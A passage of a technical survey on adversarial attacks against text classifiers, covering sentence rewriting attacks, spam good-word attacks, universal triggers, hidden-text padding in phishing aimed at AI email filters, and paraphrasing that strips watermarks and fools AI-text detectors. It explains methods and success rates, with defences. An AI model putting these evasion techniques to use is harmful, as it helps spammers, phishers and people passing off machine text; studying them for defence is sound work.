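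The two attacks also fail in different ways. PWWS changed "flat, misguided comedy" to "unconditional, misadvise comedy", which is nonsense but clearly not praise. DILMA changed it to "witty and misguide good comedy", which is mostly praise. However, crowd workers gave about 70% of the altered SST-2 sentences their original label, whichever of five attacks had produced them, so DILMA was no worse on average.

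### Replacing words until the sentence is new

RewritingSampler, described by Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni (2020), in *Rewriting Meaningful Sentences via Conditional BERT Sampling*, gets to a new sentence by replacing words over and over at random positions. At each step it hides a word and draws a replacement w with a probability proportional to

p_BERT(w) × exp(−κ · max(0, σ − cos(R(x′), R(x)))).

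R(x) is the sum of the vectors of all content words in the text. If the text with w in it stays above the similarity threshold σ, the second factor is 1 and w's chance of being chosen depends on BERT alone. Below the threshold, the factor shrinks fast. With κ = 1,000, the value used in the experiments, a similarity 0.005 below σ cuts that chance to less than 1% of what BERT alone would give.

Because the test applies to the whole sentence, a word can be replaced by one with a different meaning. RewritingSampler turned "Turkey is put on track for EU membership" into "EU puts Turkey on track for full membership", and BERT's label changed from world news to business. TextFooler would have rejected replacing "Turkey" with "EU" and "EU" with "full".

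However, a sum of vectors ignores word order. "Turkey puts EU on track for full membership" has the same R, so this test does not distinguish the EU admitting Turkey from Turkey admitting the EU. One published rewrite turns a report that the Eagles, an American football team, had beaten the Browns into one in which a team "routs the Eagles".

For sentiment, RewritingSampler has a further problem: its rewrites can turn a negative review into a positive one. It deliberately uses a separate language model for each label, trained on texts with the *other* labels, so that its rewrites are more likely to be misclassified. A model trained only on positive reviews therefore rewrites the negative ones. In one example, a critic's doubt that a film would be "all that interesting" became a statement that it was "just as interesting". PLAT, the phrase-level attack, used class-specific models for the opposite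 purpose, to reject phrases that suited the wrong label.

To compare RewritingSampler with TextFooler, Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni limit perplexity and similarity but not edit distance. An altered text counts only if its perplexity is at most λ times the original's and the cosine between the two sums is at least ε. The strict limits are λ = 2 and ε = 0.95, and the loose ones are λ = 5 and ε = 0.90. BERT's accuracies under attack are given below. On news, RewritingSampler replaces one word at a time.

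| Texts | Strict: TextFooler | Strict: RewritingSampler | Loose: TextFooler | Loose: RewritingSampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 84.0% | 76.8% | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Film-review sentences | 60.1% | 60.7% | 38.7% | 26.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 49.1% | 23.5% | 20.3% | 16.6% |
| Full film reviews | 26.7% | 22.2% | 15.0% | 14.2% |

The gap was wider on textual entailment. With λ = 2 and ε = 0.90, BERT's accuracy on SNLI was 78.4% under TextFooler and 48.4% under RewritingSampler.

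Some of this advantage comes from the set-up. TextFooler did not take these limits into account when generating texts, and Xu and colleagues discarded the finished texts that broke them, which is why its results look so much weaker than in Jin and colleagues' tests. RewritingSampler is guided by nearly the same similarity measure used to evaluate it, and it could produce up to 100 rewrites of each news item, while TextFooler produces one.

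### Scoring the whole sentence at every step

RewritingSampler accepts every word it draws and learns from the victim only afterwards. A successor by Xu and Veeramachaneni (2021), in *Attacking Text Classifiers via Sentence Rewriting Sampler*, redraws three neighbouring words at a time and then decides whether to keep them. Later versions of the attack go by the name R&R, for "rewrite and rollback", because they also put original words back where the attack can do without them. The decision depends on a critique score for the whole text:

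C(x′) = −5 · max(ppl(x′)/ppl(x) − 1, 0)² − 500 · max(0.95 − sim(x′, x), 0)² − 3 · max(log p(y | x′) − log p(y′ | x′), 0).

Here y′ is the most probable wrong label. The paper prints the two terms of the last difference in the opposite order, but its explanation requires the order shown here. The score reaches its maximum of 0 when the text is at least as predictable as the original, similar enough to it, and misclassified.

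Suppose a version of the restaurant review has a perplexity 10% above the original's and a similarity of 0.90, and still scores 0.60 for "positive". Its critique score is −0.05 − 1.25 − 1.22 = −2.52. If a further change raises the similarity to 0.93 and lowers "positive" to 0.55, the critique score rises to −0.85 and the attack keeps the change. The attack would usually reject a change in the other direction, from −0.85 to −2.52, but it accepts one with a probability of exp(−2.52), or 8%, to avoid getting stuck. Unlike a greedy word attack, it can also accept a change that makes the sentence more fluent without affecting the label.

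The next table compares the attack with TextFooler when both target BERT. The edit counts for word-level attacks are averages over several such attacks. A perplexity ratio of 7.0 means the altered texts have seven times the perplexity of the originals.

| Texts | Accuracy: TextFooler | Rewriting | Edits: word-level attacks | Rewriting | Perplexity ratio: TextFooler | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
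| News | 12.5% | 11.6% | 4.8 | 13.5 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Film-review sentences | 9.5% | 2.2% | 2.6 | 7.0 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 4.4% | 9.8% | 24.5 | 54.8 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Full film reviews | 6.3% | 9.8% | 50.9 | 87.9 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

The rewrites are about as predictable as the originals, even though they contain two or three times as many edits. TextFooler does better on long texts, where 200 rounds of changing three words cover too little of the text. The attack makes 50 rewrites of each text, so it has to query the victim for the probabilities of about 10,000 proposals, while TextFooler needs only a few hundred queries for a news item.

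Much of the damage doesn't depend on the victim model's output. When Xu and Veeramachaneni removed the last term from the critique score, the attack just produced fluent rewrites similar to the originals. These still reduced BERT's accuracy to 67% on news and 37% on film-review sentences, compared with 10% and 1% for the full attack in the same test. Earlier work with SCPN had found the same thing using ten paraphrases from fixed templates.

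Fluent rewrites often no longer fit the original label. On film-review sentences, the version in the table had the highest sentence-encoder similarity of all the attacks tested, 0.90, but crowd workers gave only 57.5% of its texts the original label, compared with 73.5% for TextFooler. In one example with a similarity of 0.96, "well-nigh unendurable" became "well-nigh dead-on". Replacing the encoder with a network that reads both texts together raised the share that kept the original label to 71.3%.

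Workers gave rewritten news articles their original label 79.5% of the time, about as often as they did for unaltered articles (80.0%). A rewrite can change many of the facts in a story without changing its topic. In one article, the swimmer Michael Phelps gives up his place in a relay for a team-mate. In the rewrite he is disqualified from the relay, but the story is still about sport.

### Large language models and small changes

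A large language model can rewrite a whole sentence at once, in any style. For example, "The manager subsequently offered an apology and a replacement" has the same content as the review but a more formal tone. Qi and colleagues proposed style transfer as an attack in 2021. If a classifier has learned to associate a tone with a label, changing the tone may change the predicted label even when the content stays the same.

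*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) compared several kinds of rewriting, including simplification and paraphrase, as attacks on misinformation classifiers. Moving a text to a different register worked best in all four tasks, but not by much. In propaganda detection, it scored 0.263 on the BODEGA score, which combines success with similarity, against 0.242 for plain rephrasing.

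Their attack, TREPAT, combines sentence rewriting with word-level editing. It splits a text into fragments of about a sentence and has a language model rephrase each. Then it compares every rephrasing with the original and breaks the difference into separate changes. If the model wrote "The manager said sorry and brought us a fresh bowl", TREPAT would extract two:

- "apologised" → "said sorry"
- "replaced it" → "brought us a fresh bowl"

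TREPAT would ignore the missing "Then", because pure insertions and deletions often come from text that has moved within the sentence, and applying one without the other would lose or repeat that text. It then applies the remaining changes one after another with a beam search, guided by the victim classifier's probabilities, until the label changes. If it runs out of changes first, it has the best version so far rephrased and continues the search from there.

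Przybyła and colleagues allowed 50 queries per text, in line with their estimate that social media platforms accept 10 to 100 posts a day from one user. The table gives success rates against BERT, with the automatically measured similarity of the altered texts to the originals in brackets. "Whole rephrasings" is a simpler version of TREPAT that submits the language model's output without breaking it up.

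| Task | Average words | BERT-Attack | BeamAttack | Whole rephrasings | TREPAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 34.6% (0.72) | 24.0% (0.78) | 56.3% (0.54) | 38.7% (0.71) |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 30.9% (0.76) | 10.1% (0.90) | 64.4% (0.73) | 44.4% (0.82) |
| Rumours | 320 | 5.3% (0.53) | 3.6% (0.88) | 17.1% (0.69) | 14.2% (0.87) |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 | 0% | 0% | 30.0% (0.90) | 18.5% (0.94) |

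Whole rephrasings fool the classifier more often than TREPAT's smaller changes in every task, but the smaller changes stay closer to the original text. Classifiers built on Gemma, a much larger language model than BERT, were not consistently harder to fool than those built on BERT.

BERT-Attack scored zero on news because ranking the words of a 709-word article uses up the 50 queries long before the first replacement. When Przybyła and colleagues had it pick words in random order, it succeeded on 11% of the articles. Word-level search catches up when more queries are allowed, and BeamAttack was competitive again at 250 queries per text.

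Przybyła and colleagues also had two linguists compare successful texts from TREPAT with those from the best word-level attack for the same task. When the linguists had a preference, they judged TREPAT's text closer in meaning to the original in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. Their preferences on naturalness were mixed, and in fact-checking they favored the word-level texts in 60% of cases. TREPAT can combine parts of different rephrasings that don't fit together, as in "their sincerely-held belief beliefs". Because the linguists chose between two altered texts, the one they preferred may still have changed the original meaning.

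TREPAT needs the victim classifier's probabilities, but a platform's users can normally see only whether a post is up. Przybyła and colleagues say they chose this requirement partly to make the method useful to platforms and not to attackers.

### Ten queries and a yes or no

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on fact-checking pipelines, which search for evidence about a claim and then judge whether the claim is true. The attack gets ten tries and uses only the pipeline's answer, "true" or "false", without probabilities. One language model rewrites the claim. If the attempt fails, a second one uses all the attempts so far to revise the first one's instructions. A rewrite must also pass two automatic similarity tests, a language model's check that the claim is still the same,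 and a fluency check.

The experiments used 500 political statements. Verifact and ICL are research systems that combine Google searches with a language model. Perplexity's Sonar searches the web live, and ClaimBuster is an older system that matches keywords. The "rewriter alone" column shows results without the second model.

| Victim | TextFooler | CLARE | Rewriter alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
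| Perplexity | 1.2% | 0.5% | 14.6% | 20.0% |
| ICL | 3.1% | 3.9% | 20.1% | 30.4% |
| Verifact | 2.2% | 1.5% | 35.9% | 40.3% |
| ClaimBuster | 23.9% | 26.6% | 95.0% | 97.0% |

The 97% figure for ClaimBuster is less serious than it looks, because Bethany and colleagues counted "not enough information" as a wrong answer. A keyword search that finds nothing for a reworded claim has failed, but it hasn't labelled a false claim as true.

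The comparison puts TextFooler and CLARE at a large disadvantage. Both need probabilities, so they attacked a RoBERTa classifier instead of the pipelines, and the table shows how often the resulting texts also fooled the pipelines. They were also limited to ten queries to RoBERTa, although an attacker could query their own classifier without limit. Ten queries are hardly enough to rank the words of one sentence. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge the unequal access but argue from the rewriter-alone results that rewriting accounts for most of the gap. Those results don't show this, because the rewriter alone could also test its attempts on the real pipeline. A hard-label word attack given the same ten answers would have been a fairer comparison.

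The second model helps, adding 10 percentage points against ICL and 5 against Perplexity. The paper says it helps most against the most robust systems, but the gain is smaller against Perplexity, which is the most robust of the four.

It is harder to tell how many of the successes are genuine. Successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals, more complicated, and full of words like "reportedly" and "might". Bethany and colleagues regard these as changes of style, but they can also change whether a claim is true. "The bridge is unsafe" may be false while "The bridge is reportedly unsafe" is true, because somebody did report it, and a pipeline that answers "true" to the second has made no mistake. The language model's check should catch such cases, but nobody reviewed the successful attacks by hand. Three annotators looked only at 200 other pairs, which were used to set the similarity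 thresholds.

The added complexity also suggests a defence, which is to have a language model simplify each claim before it enters the pipeline. This cut the attack's success rate from 30.4% to 10.6% against ICL and from 20.0% to 10.4% against Perplexity, but ClaimBuster still failed on 58.3%. A harder test would be an attacker who knows about the simplifier and looks for rewrites that still work after simplification. The attack and several of the systems it targeted also ran on language models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and newer models could make the attack more or less successful.

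## Adding text to a paragraph and rewriting it

An attacker can also add new sentences without changing the original ones. Adding "The restaurant is opposite the station" to the restaurant review gives readers another fact without changing the diner's verdict. The label is therefore more likely to stay correct than after a paraphrase, provided the new text does not contradict the original or include another verdict. The other way to attack a paragraph is to rewrite several sentences together, which researchers have mostly used to disguise machine-written text.

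### How harmless words outweigh the rest

The effect of added text is easiest to see in naive Bayes, the method behind many early spam filters. It works like the simple classifier from the discussion of rare words, with one weight per word, plus a starting value for how common spam is:

log-odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σᵢ log [P(wᵢ | spam) / P(wᵢ | legitimate)]

Suppose a message scores +4, which corresponds to a 98% probability of spam, and the filter blocks anything above 0. The spammer adds ten harmless words, each with a weight of −0.5. The new score is

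4 + 10 × (−0.5) = −1,

or a 27% probability of spam, and the message gets through. None of the ten words is strong evidence. A weight of −0.5 means only that a word is about 1.65 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam.

When a classifier sums word weights, added words change the label by outweighing the original ones. This is often called dilution, although the original words keep their full weight. Neutral words, with a weight of 0, would not change the sum. If the classifier averaged the weights instead, neutral words would pull the average towards 0, but never past it.

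According to Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006), the spam filters SpamBayes and DSPAM ignore how often a word appears within a message, while POPFile counts every occurrence. Repeating one harmless word ten times could therefore be as effective against POPFile as adding ten different ones.

### Good words and spam filters

The spammer still has to find words with negative weights. Paul Graham, who helped to popularise Bayesian spam filters, argued in 2002 that this was nearly impossible, because the words that most strongly mark a person's mail as legitimate are the names of their friends and terms from their work, which a stranger cannot guess.

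*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes tests that John Graham-Cumming of the POPFile project ran in 2004. Adding random words to spam got only 0.04% of the altered messages past the filter. He then sent 10,000 messages with random additions to a single user and used a remote image in each to detect whether it had arrived. By training a second filter on the results, he found a small set of words that could get spam through. The attack was impractical, and it fails if the mail program does not load remote images.

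*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how many words an attacker needs to add to a spam message to get it past a filter. Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. Both filters add up one weight per word, but the maximum entropy filter chooses its weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. For methods that rely on a collection of ordinary English, it gives the best result from four collections.

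| How the attacker picks the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Makes it worse | Makes it worse | 0 |
| Common in English | 898 | 845 | 0 |
| Common in English, rare in spam | 112 | 149 | 0 |
| First helpful words found by testing | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
| Most helpful words found by testing | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

Adding random words backfired because spammers had already used them so often in their messages that an arbitrary dictionary word had become slight evidence of spam. Graham's argument was also too optimistic, because an attacker could find useful words without querying the filter by comparing public news articles with public spam. However, the collection that worked best against one filter worked worst against the other.

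The attacks with queries need only the filter's labels. The spammer starts with a legitimate message and a spam message and changes one word at a time until two versions that differ by a single word get different labels. The spammer then tests words by adding them to the version that is only just spam. If adding a word changes the label to "legitimate", the word has a negative weight. A few thousand queries would be a lot for one email, but the spammer can reuse the resulting list of words in millions.

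The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes before any attack, but it took fewer good words to fool once the attacker could test them. Its training allowed large weights, which made it both more accurate and more vulnerable. Its single best word supplied 63% of the change in score needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek trained it to keep its weights smaller, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to fool than naive Bayes.

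Retraining worked better. The attacks had cut blocked spam by between 63% and almost 100%, but after the filters trained on attacked messages, they blocked about as much as they had before the attacks. The attacker in this test kept using the same word list, though. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

Retraining can also make a filter worse, because if the training spam contains ordinary words, it may start to treat them as signs of spam in legitimate mail. Graham-Cumming describes an experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd in which common English words in the training spam lowered a filter's precision (the share of blocked messages that were spam) from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

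### Sentences that compete for attention

Good words mislead a classifier through their number, but a single sentence can also mislead a system if it resembles the text the system is meant to find. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) showed this for programs that answer questions about a paragraph. That task differs from classification but depends on the same ability to tell relevant text from irrelevant text.

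In one example, the paragraph says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. The attack adds a sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The correct answer is still Elway, because the added sentence is about a different person, number and event, but the system answered "Jeff Dean".

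The attack builds such sentences in four steps:

1. Change the question so that the new sentence cannot answer it, by swapping names and numbers for similar ones and adjectives and nouns for their opposites.
2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as a person's name for a person's name.
3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 grammatical rules.
4. Have crowd workers correct the language and throw out any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

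The system mistakes a sentence that shares the question's words for one that answers it. This is the same excessive stability that the scrambling experiments revealed.

Jia and Liang scored the answers by F1, which measures the word overlap between the given answer and the correct one. They also tried ten-word strings picked by a search that ignored grammar. These are the averages for four systems.

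| Text added to the paragraph | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| One approved sentence, chosen at random | 43% |
| The most damaging of up to five approved sentences | 31% |
| Ten common words | 46% |
| Ten words, which may come from the question | 7% |

The most damaging approved sentence also reduced the average score of sixteen published systems from 75% to 36%. People scored 92.6% on the original paragraphs and 89.2% with a random approved sentence added, so the additions hardly confused them. Of the systems' wrong answers, 97% came from the added sentence.

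The nonsense strings worked well only against the system that the search had targeted. One set cut its target's F1 to 5% but left the other three systems between 46% and 61%. Grammatical sentences that the attack had selected against the same target cut all four systems to between 33% and 37%. These sentences transferred better because a plausible distractor exploits a weakness that the systems share, while the ten-word nonsense strings exploit the quirks of one network.

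Retraining one system on the attack raised its F1 from 35% to 70%. The score fell to 39% when Jia and Liang used different fake answers and put the new sentence at the start of the paragraph. The system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph and a few familiar names.

The same kind of distractor can mislead a classifier. If the diner adds "The bakery next door was dreadful" to the restaurant review, the review is still positive about the restaurant, but a classifier that relies on the word "dreadful" regardless of what it describes may change its label.

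### One phrase for every text

Universal triggers extend the economy of the good-word list to neural networks. A trigger is a fixed string of words that an attacker puts in front of any text to get a chosen wrong label. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, look for the trigger t that minimises the average loss for the wrong label ỹ over many texts x:

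t* = argminₜ E[ L(ỹ, f(t; x)) ]

The search starts with a trigger such as "the the the" in front of a batch of texts. It computes the gradient of the loss for each position in the trigger, averages it over the batch, and uses HotFlip's approximation to estimate which words would lower the loss the most. A beam search tests the best candidates, and the process repeats with new batches. The search requires white-box access, but anyone can use the finished trigger without querying the model first.

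Against an LSTM that labels film-review sentences, the search produced the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive sentences from 86% to 29%. Another trigger, "comedy comedy blutarsky", cut accuracy on negative sentences from 87% to 24%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy further. On positive sentences, a one-word trigger cut accuracy to 46%, and a ten-word trigger cut it to 13%.

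In textual entailment, putting the word "nobody" in front of the second sentence of each pair reduced accuracy on true entailments from 89% to 0.03%. The accuracy of a classifier that was not used to find the word fell from 91% to 0.5%. Wallace and colleagues attribute this to a pattern in the training data, where certain words tend to go with certain labels regardless of the first sentence. The result clearly shows that classifiers rely on this pattern, but the altered pairs are doubtful as adversarial examples. "Nobody a man is walking" has no clear meaning, and some readers would take "nobody" as a denial, which would make "contradiction" a reasonable answer.

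The film-review triggers are easy to spot because they are nonsense. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, note that the words in "zoning tapping fiennes" occur on average 14 times in the training data, while words in ordinary sentences average 6,700. Their attack uses a text generator to produce more natural phrases. Like Zhao, Dua and Singh's sentence attack, it searches among the numbers that the generator turns into text. It follows the gradient but stays within a fixed distance of its starting point, because points further away tend to produce bad English. After 256 searches, it picks a trigger that greatly lowers the classifier's accuracy and is reasonably predictable according to a language model.

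| Eight-word triggers | No trigger | Earlier method | Natural trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on positive sentences | 89.0% | 15.5% | 27.0% |
| Accuracy on negative sentences | 82.6% | 2.9% | 8.6% |
| Attacked texts that raters called natural | 83.1% | 22.8% | 44.3% |

The last row covers triggers of three, five and eight words. The more natural triggers did somewhat less damage and still read oddly. The one for positive sentences was "the accident forced the empty windows shut down". It contains none of the sentiment words that both attacks exclude, but "accident" still has negative connotations. Song and colleagues asked raters whether the texts sounded natural, but not whether they still sounded positive.

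Triggers found on the LSTM also lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy, by 14 percentage points on positive sentences and 51 on negative ones.

### Padding in phishing emails

Spammers are still adding harmless text twenty years after the good-word experiments, now to try to mislead large language models. In *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media* (May 2026), the email security company Sublime Security described phishing emails filled with hidden text, in one case an Adidas newsletter and in another a whole romance novel. The recipient sees only the phishing message, but a program that reads the email's underlying code also reads the hidden text.

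Hiding the added text removes the usual difficulty with label preservation, because a human reader sees the same email as before and gives it the same label. A simple check for hidden text is to compare what the classifier reads with what the mail program displays.

It is less clear whether the padding works. "We did not see it work," Luke Wescott of Sublime told IT Brew, a technology news site, though he could imagine it working in some situation. He had seen a few dozen distinct cases of padding in the week of the interview. Hackread's headline, *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams*, therefore goes beyond what the people who found the emails had observed.

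OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an AI-generated summary of findings by the security company Barracuda, gives a much larger number and treats all million emails as successful evasions. But a count of padded emails shows only how widely the method is used. Measuring its success would require sending the same phishing messages with and without the padding to the same filters and comparing how many got through.

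The naive Bayes sum does not predict how a language model will classify the text, because a language model does not add up fixed weights. It can in principle detect that a romance novel has nothing to do with a request for a password, and it might even treat the mismatch as suspicious.

### Text beyond the input limit

Long padding can also work by pushing the original text past the classifier's input limit. If a spammer puts 600 tokens of newsletter in front of the spam message from the earlier example, a BERT classifier that keeps only the first 512 tokens processes none of the spam. The words that scored +4 no longer count, so the padding doesn't have to outweigh them.

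The position of the added text matters here, unlike in naive Bayes. If the same 600 tokens came after a short message, the classifier would still read the message. ModernBERT's higher limit leaves room for both the newsletter and the message, but a novel would exceed it.

A developer can close this gap by splitting a long text into sections, classifying each one, and blocking the message if any section looks like spam. This also helps against dilution, because padding in one section doesn't lower the spam score of another. However, it causes more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless sections and its errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10%, of harmless messages with ten sections. The developer then has to raise the threshold for each section, which lets some spam through.

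### Rewriting a paragraph with DIPPER

An attacker who wants to pass off a machine-written essay as their own has to rewrite all of it. Adding text does not help, because an AI-text detector checks the whole text for signs of machine writing. A paraphraser that handles one sentence at a time leaves the sentence order and the breaks between sentences unchanged, and it can get wrong what "it" or "she" refers to.

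In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) built DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter paraphraser for longer passages. They trained it on pairs of paragraphs with the same content in different words, taken from novels that several people had translated into English. Two translators of the same paragraph choose different words and often divide it into sentences differently.

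To make a training example, a program matches the sentences of one translation with those of the other. It takes a few consecutive sentences from the first translation as the target and shuffles the matching sentences from the second to make the input. DIPPER learns to turn the input into the target, with the rest of the first translation as context. Without the shuffling, the input and target would rarely differ in the order of their content, because translators mostly follow the order of the original. The training set contained 6.3 million pairs.

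Each example also includes two numbers that measure how much the input differs from the target. Training on these numbers lets a user later set them to request a light or heavy rewrite from DIPPER.

The first control, for word diversity, depends on how many words the two passages share. "Then the manager apologised and replaced it" has seven words, and "The manager said sorry and brought us a fresh bowl" has ten. They share three ("the", "manager" and "and"), so their overlap is

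F1 = 2 × 3 / (7 + 10) ≈ 0.35,

which means that roughly 65% of the wording differs. On DIPPER's scale, which runs from 0 to 100 in steps of 20, that is closest to 60.

The second control, for content order, uses Kendall's tau, a measure of how far two orderings agree:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

τ is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The restaurant review's five sentences form ten pairs. Moving "We will go back" to the front reverses the four pairs that include it, so τ = (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. In DIPPER's training data, the same formula is applied to the words that the two passages share.

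### What DIPPER did to the detectors of 2023

A detector scores each text and labels it machine-written if the score passes a threshold. Krishna and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of human-written texts. They consider even this rate too high for practical use, because it would mean ten false accusations for every 1,000 honest essays. The table shows how many machine-written continuations of Wikipedia passages each detector caught at that threshold, before and after the heaviest rewrite in the experiment.

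| Detector | GPT-2: before | After | GPT-3.5: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 57.2% | – | – |
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 4.6% | 0% | – |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6% | 14.8% | 30.0% | 15.6% |
| GPTZero | 13.9% | 1.2% | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| RankGen | 13.5% | 28.5% | 1.2% | 7.3% |

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in generated text. The language model chooses words more often from a secret "green" list that changes with the preceding word, and the detector counts the green words. DetectGPT instead relies on a language model's tendency to assign higher probability to its own text than to slightly altered versions of it.

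Most of these detectors were weak even without an attack. DetectGPT caught none of GPT-3.5's texts at this threshold, and OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. The attack also did not always work. When GPT-3.5 answered questions at length, OpenAI's classifier caught 40.5% of the answers before the heaviest rewrite and 38.1% after it. RankGen caught more texts after rewriting, an early sign that paraphrasing can make machine text easier to detect. RankGen measures how well a passage follows from the opening sentences, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that the rewritten passages followed less well.

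By an automatic measure of similarity, between 88% and 99% of the rewrites of these continuations kept their meaning. The measure averages the vectors of a text's words, much like the similarity test in RewritingSampler, so it hardly responds to changes of order. This makes it a weak test of DIPPER, which is designed to move content around, but human evaluations also supported the claim that the rewrites kept their meaning. DIPPER rewrote only three sentences at a time in these tests, which limited how far it could move content.

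Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence that matches texts by content rather than style. The company that runs the language model stores everything the model writes and searches this database for passages with the same content as a suspect text. With 15 million stored passages, the search caught 97% of paraphrased book passages and 80% of paraphrased Wikipedia passages at a 1% false positive rate. The defence needs about 50 tokens of text to work well, raises privacy concerns, and cannot cover models that people run on their own computers.

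### Paraphrasing the paraphrase

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, fed the output of a paraphraser back into it up to five times, without using the detector's results. On news passages of about 300 tokens, this cut the detection rate for watermarked text from 99.3% to 9.7% at 1% false positives. The detection rate fell from 100% to 60% for a classifier from OpenAI and from 100% to below 60% for the database search.

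A simplified calculation shows why repeated paraphrasing works so well against a watermark. Suppose half of all words are green by chance. A human text of 200 words then has about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A watermarked text might have 150, which is 7 standard deviations above the human average. If each round of paraphrasing replaces half the words without regard to colour, it halves the excess.

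| | Green words | Standard deviations above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked text | 150 | 7.1 |
| After one round | 125 | 3.5 |
| After two rounds | 112.5 | 1.8 |

A false-positive rate of 1% puts the threshold at about 2.3 standard deviations. The detector therefore catches a typical text after one round but misses it after two. A longer text would remain detectable after more rounds, because the excess grows in proportion to the length, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length.

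Paraphrasing lowered the AUROC of detectors that rely on a language model's probabilities from 96.5% to 25.2%. AUROC is the chance that a random machine text gets a higher score than a random human text, so guessing would give 50%. At 25.2%, these detectors tended to rate the paraphrases as more human than the human texts.

Sadasivan and colleagues describe the loss of quality as slight. They report that raters gave 77% of DIPPER's passages one of the top two scores for keeping the content, but their detailed results show that this figure is for the second round of paraphrasing alone. The average over all five rounds was 70%, and after the fifth it was 61%. A chat model used as the paraphraser averaged 83%. A rewrite that loses part of the argument may be useless to a student but acceptable to a spammer.

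The same paper proves a limit on all detectors that judge a text by its wording. Let TV be the total variation distance between human and machine text, which is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. A detector's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. Averaging this limit over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1 gives

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

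If the total variation distance between human and machine text were 0.1, no detector could have an AUROC above 0.595 or catch more than 11% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. Sadasivan and colleagues expect this distance to shrink as language models improve. Krishna and colleagues reply that the limit does not apply to their method, which searches a database of the model's past outputs and would work even if machine writing were indistinguishable from human writing.

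### Commercial detectors since 2025

The theorem holds, but it does not give the size of TV for the texts people write and generate. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), an audit from August 2025, suggests that TV was still large. It tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and an open-source one built on RoBERTa. The 1,992 passages covered six genres, from news and novels to restaurant reviews and résumés, with machine versions by GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Claude 4 models.

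Among passages of medium length or longer, Pangram flagged nearly all the machine texts and almost none of the human ones. The difference between these two rates is therefore close to 1, and TV must be at least as large as that difference. Better language models had not made machine writing undetectable, at least in this collection of texts.

Jabarian and Imas also ran machine-written passages through StealthGPT, a commercial tool that rewrites text to make it look human. Pangram still missed few of them, while OriginalityAI and GPTZero were susceptible. Pangram was also the only detector that could detect machine text accurately while keeping false positives to 0.5% or less. The RoBERTa detector was unsuitable for any decision with serious consequences. Results from 2023, or from an open-source detector alone, are therefore a poor guide to what the best commercial detector can do. However,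 the study does not show that AI detectors work in general, because two of the three commercial products were susceptible to a rewriting tool.

The audit's error rates are for the models and tools of mid-2025 and may not hold for those of 2026. Rewriting tools change, and vendors can train their detectors on a new tool's output, much as Lowd and Meek retrained their spam filters. Passing a text through StealthGPT is also a weaker attack than one by someone with access to the detector, who could generate many rewrites, submit each one, and keep any that the detector labels as human.

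## Changing the order of events and the links between sentences

Most attacks described so far change the wording of a text. An attacker can also reorder the sentences without rewriting them, or change only the words that link them. DIPPER, the paragraph rewriter, lets users control the order of content, but it also changes the wording, so its results do not show the effect of reordering alone.

### Coherence, discourse relations and events

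*Analyzing Neural Discourse Coherence Models* (Farag, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) defines coherence as the properties of a text that indicate how its parts connect to convey the meaning of the whole. In the restaurant review, "it" connects the third sentence to the soup in the second, and "Then" places the apology after the complaint.

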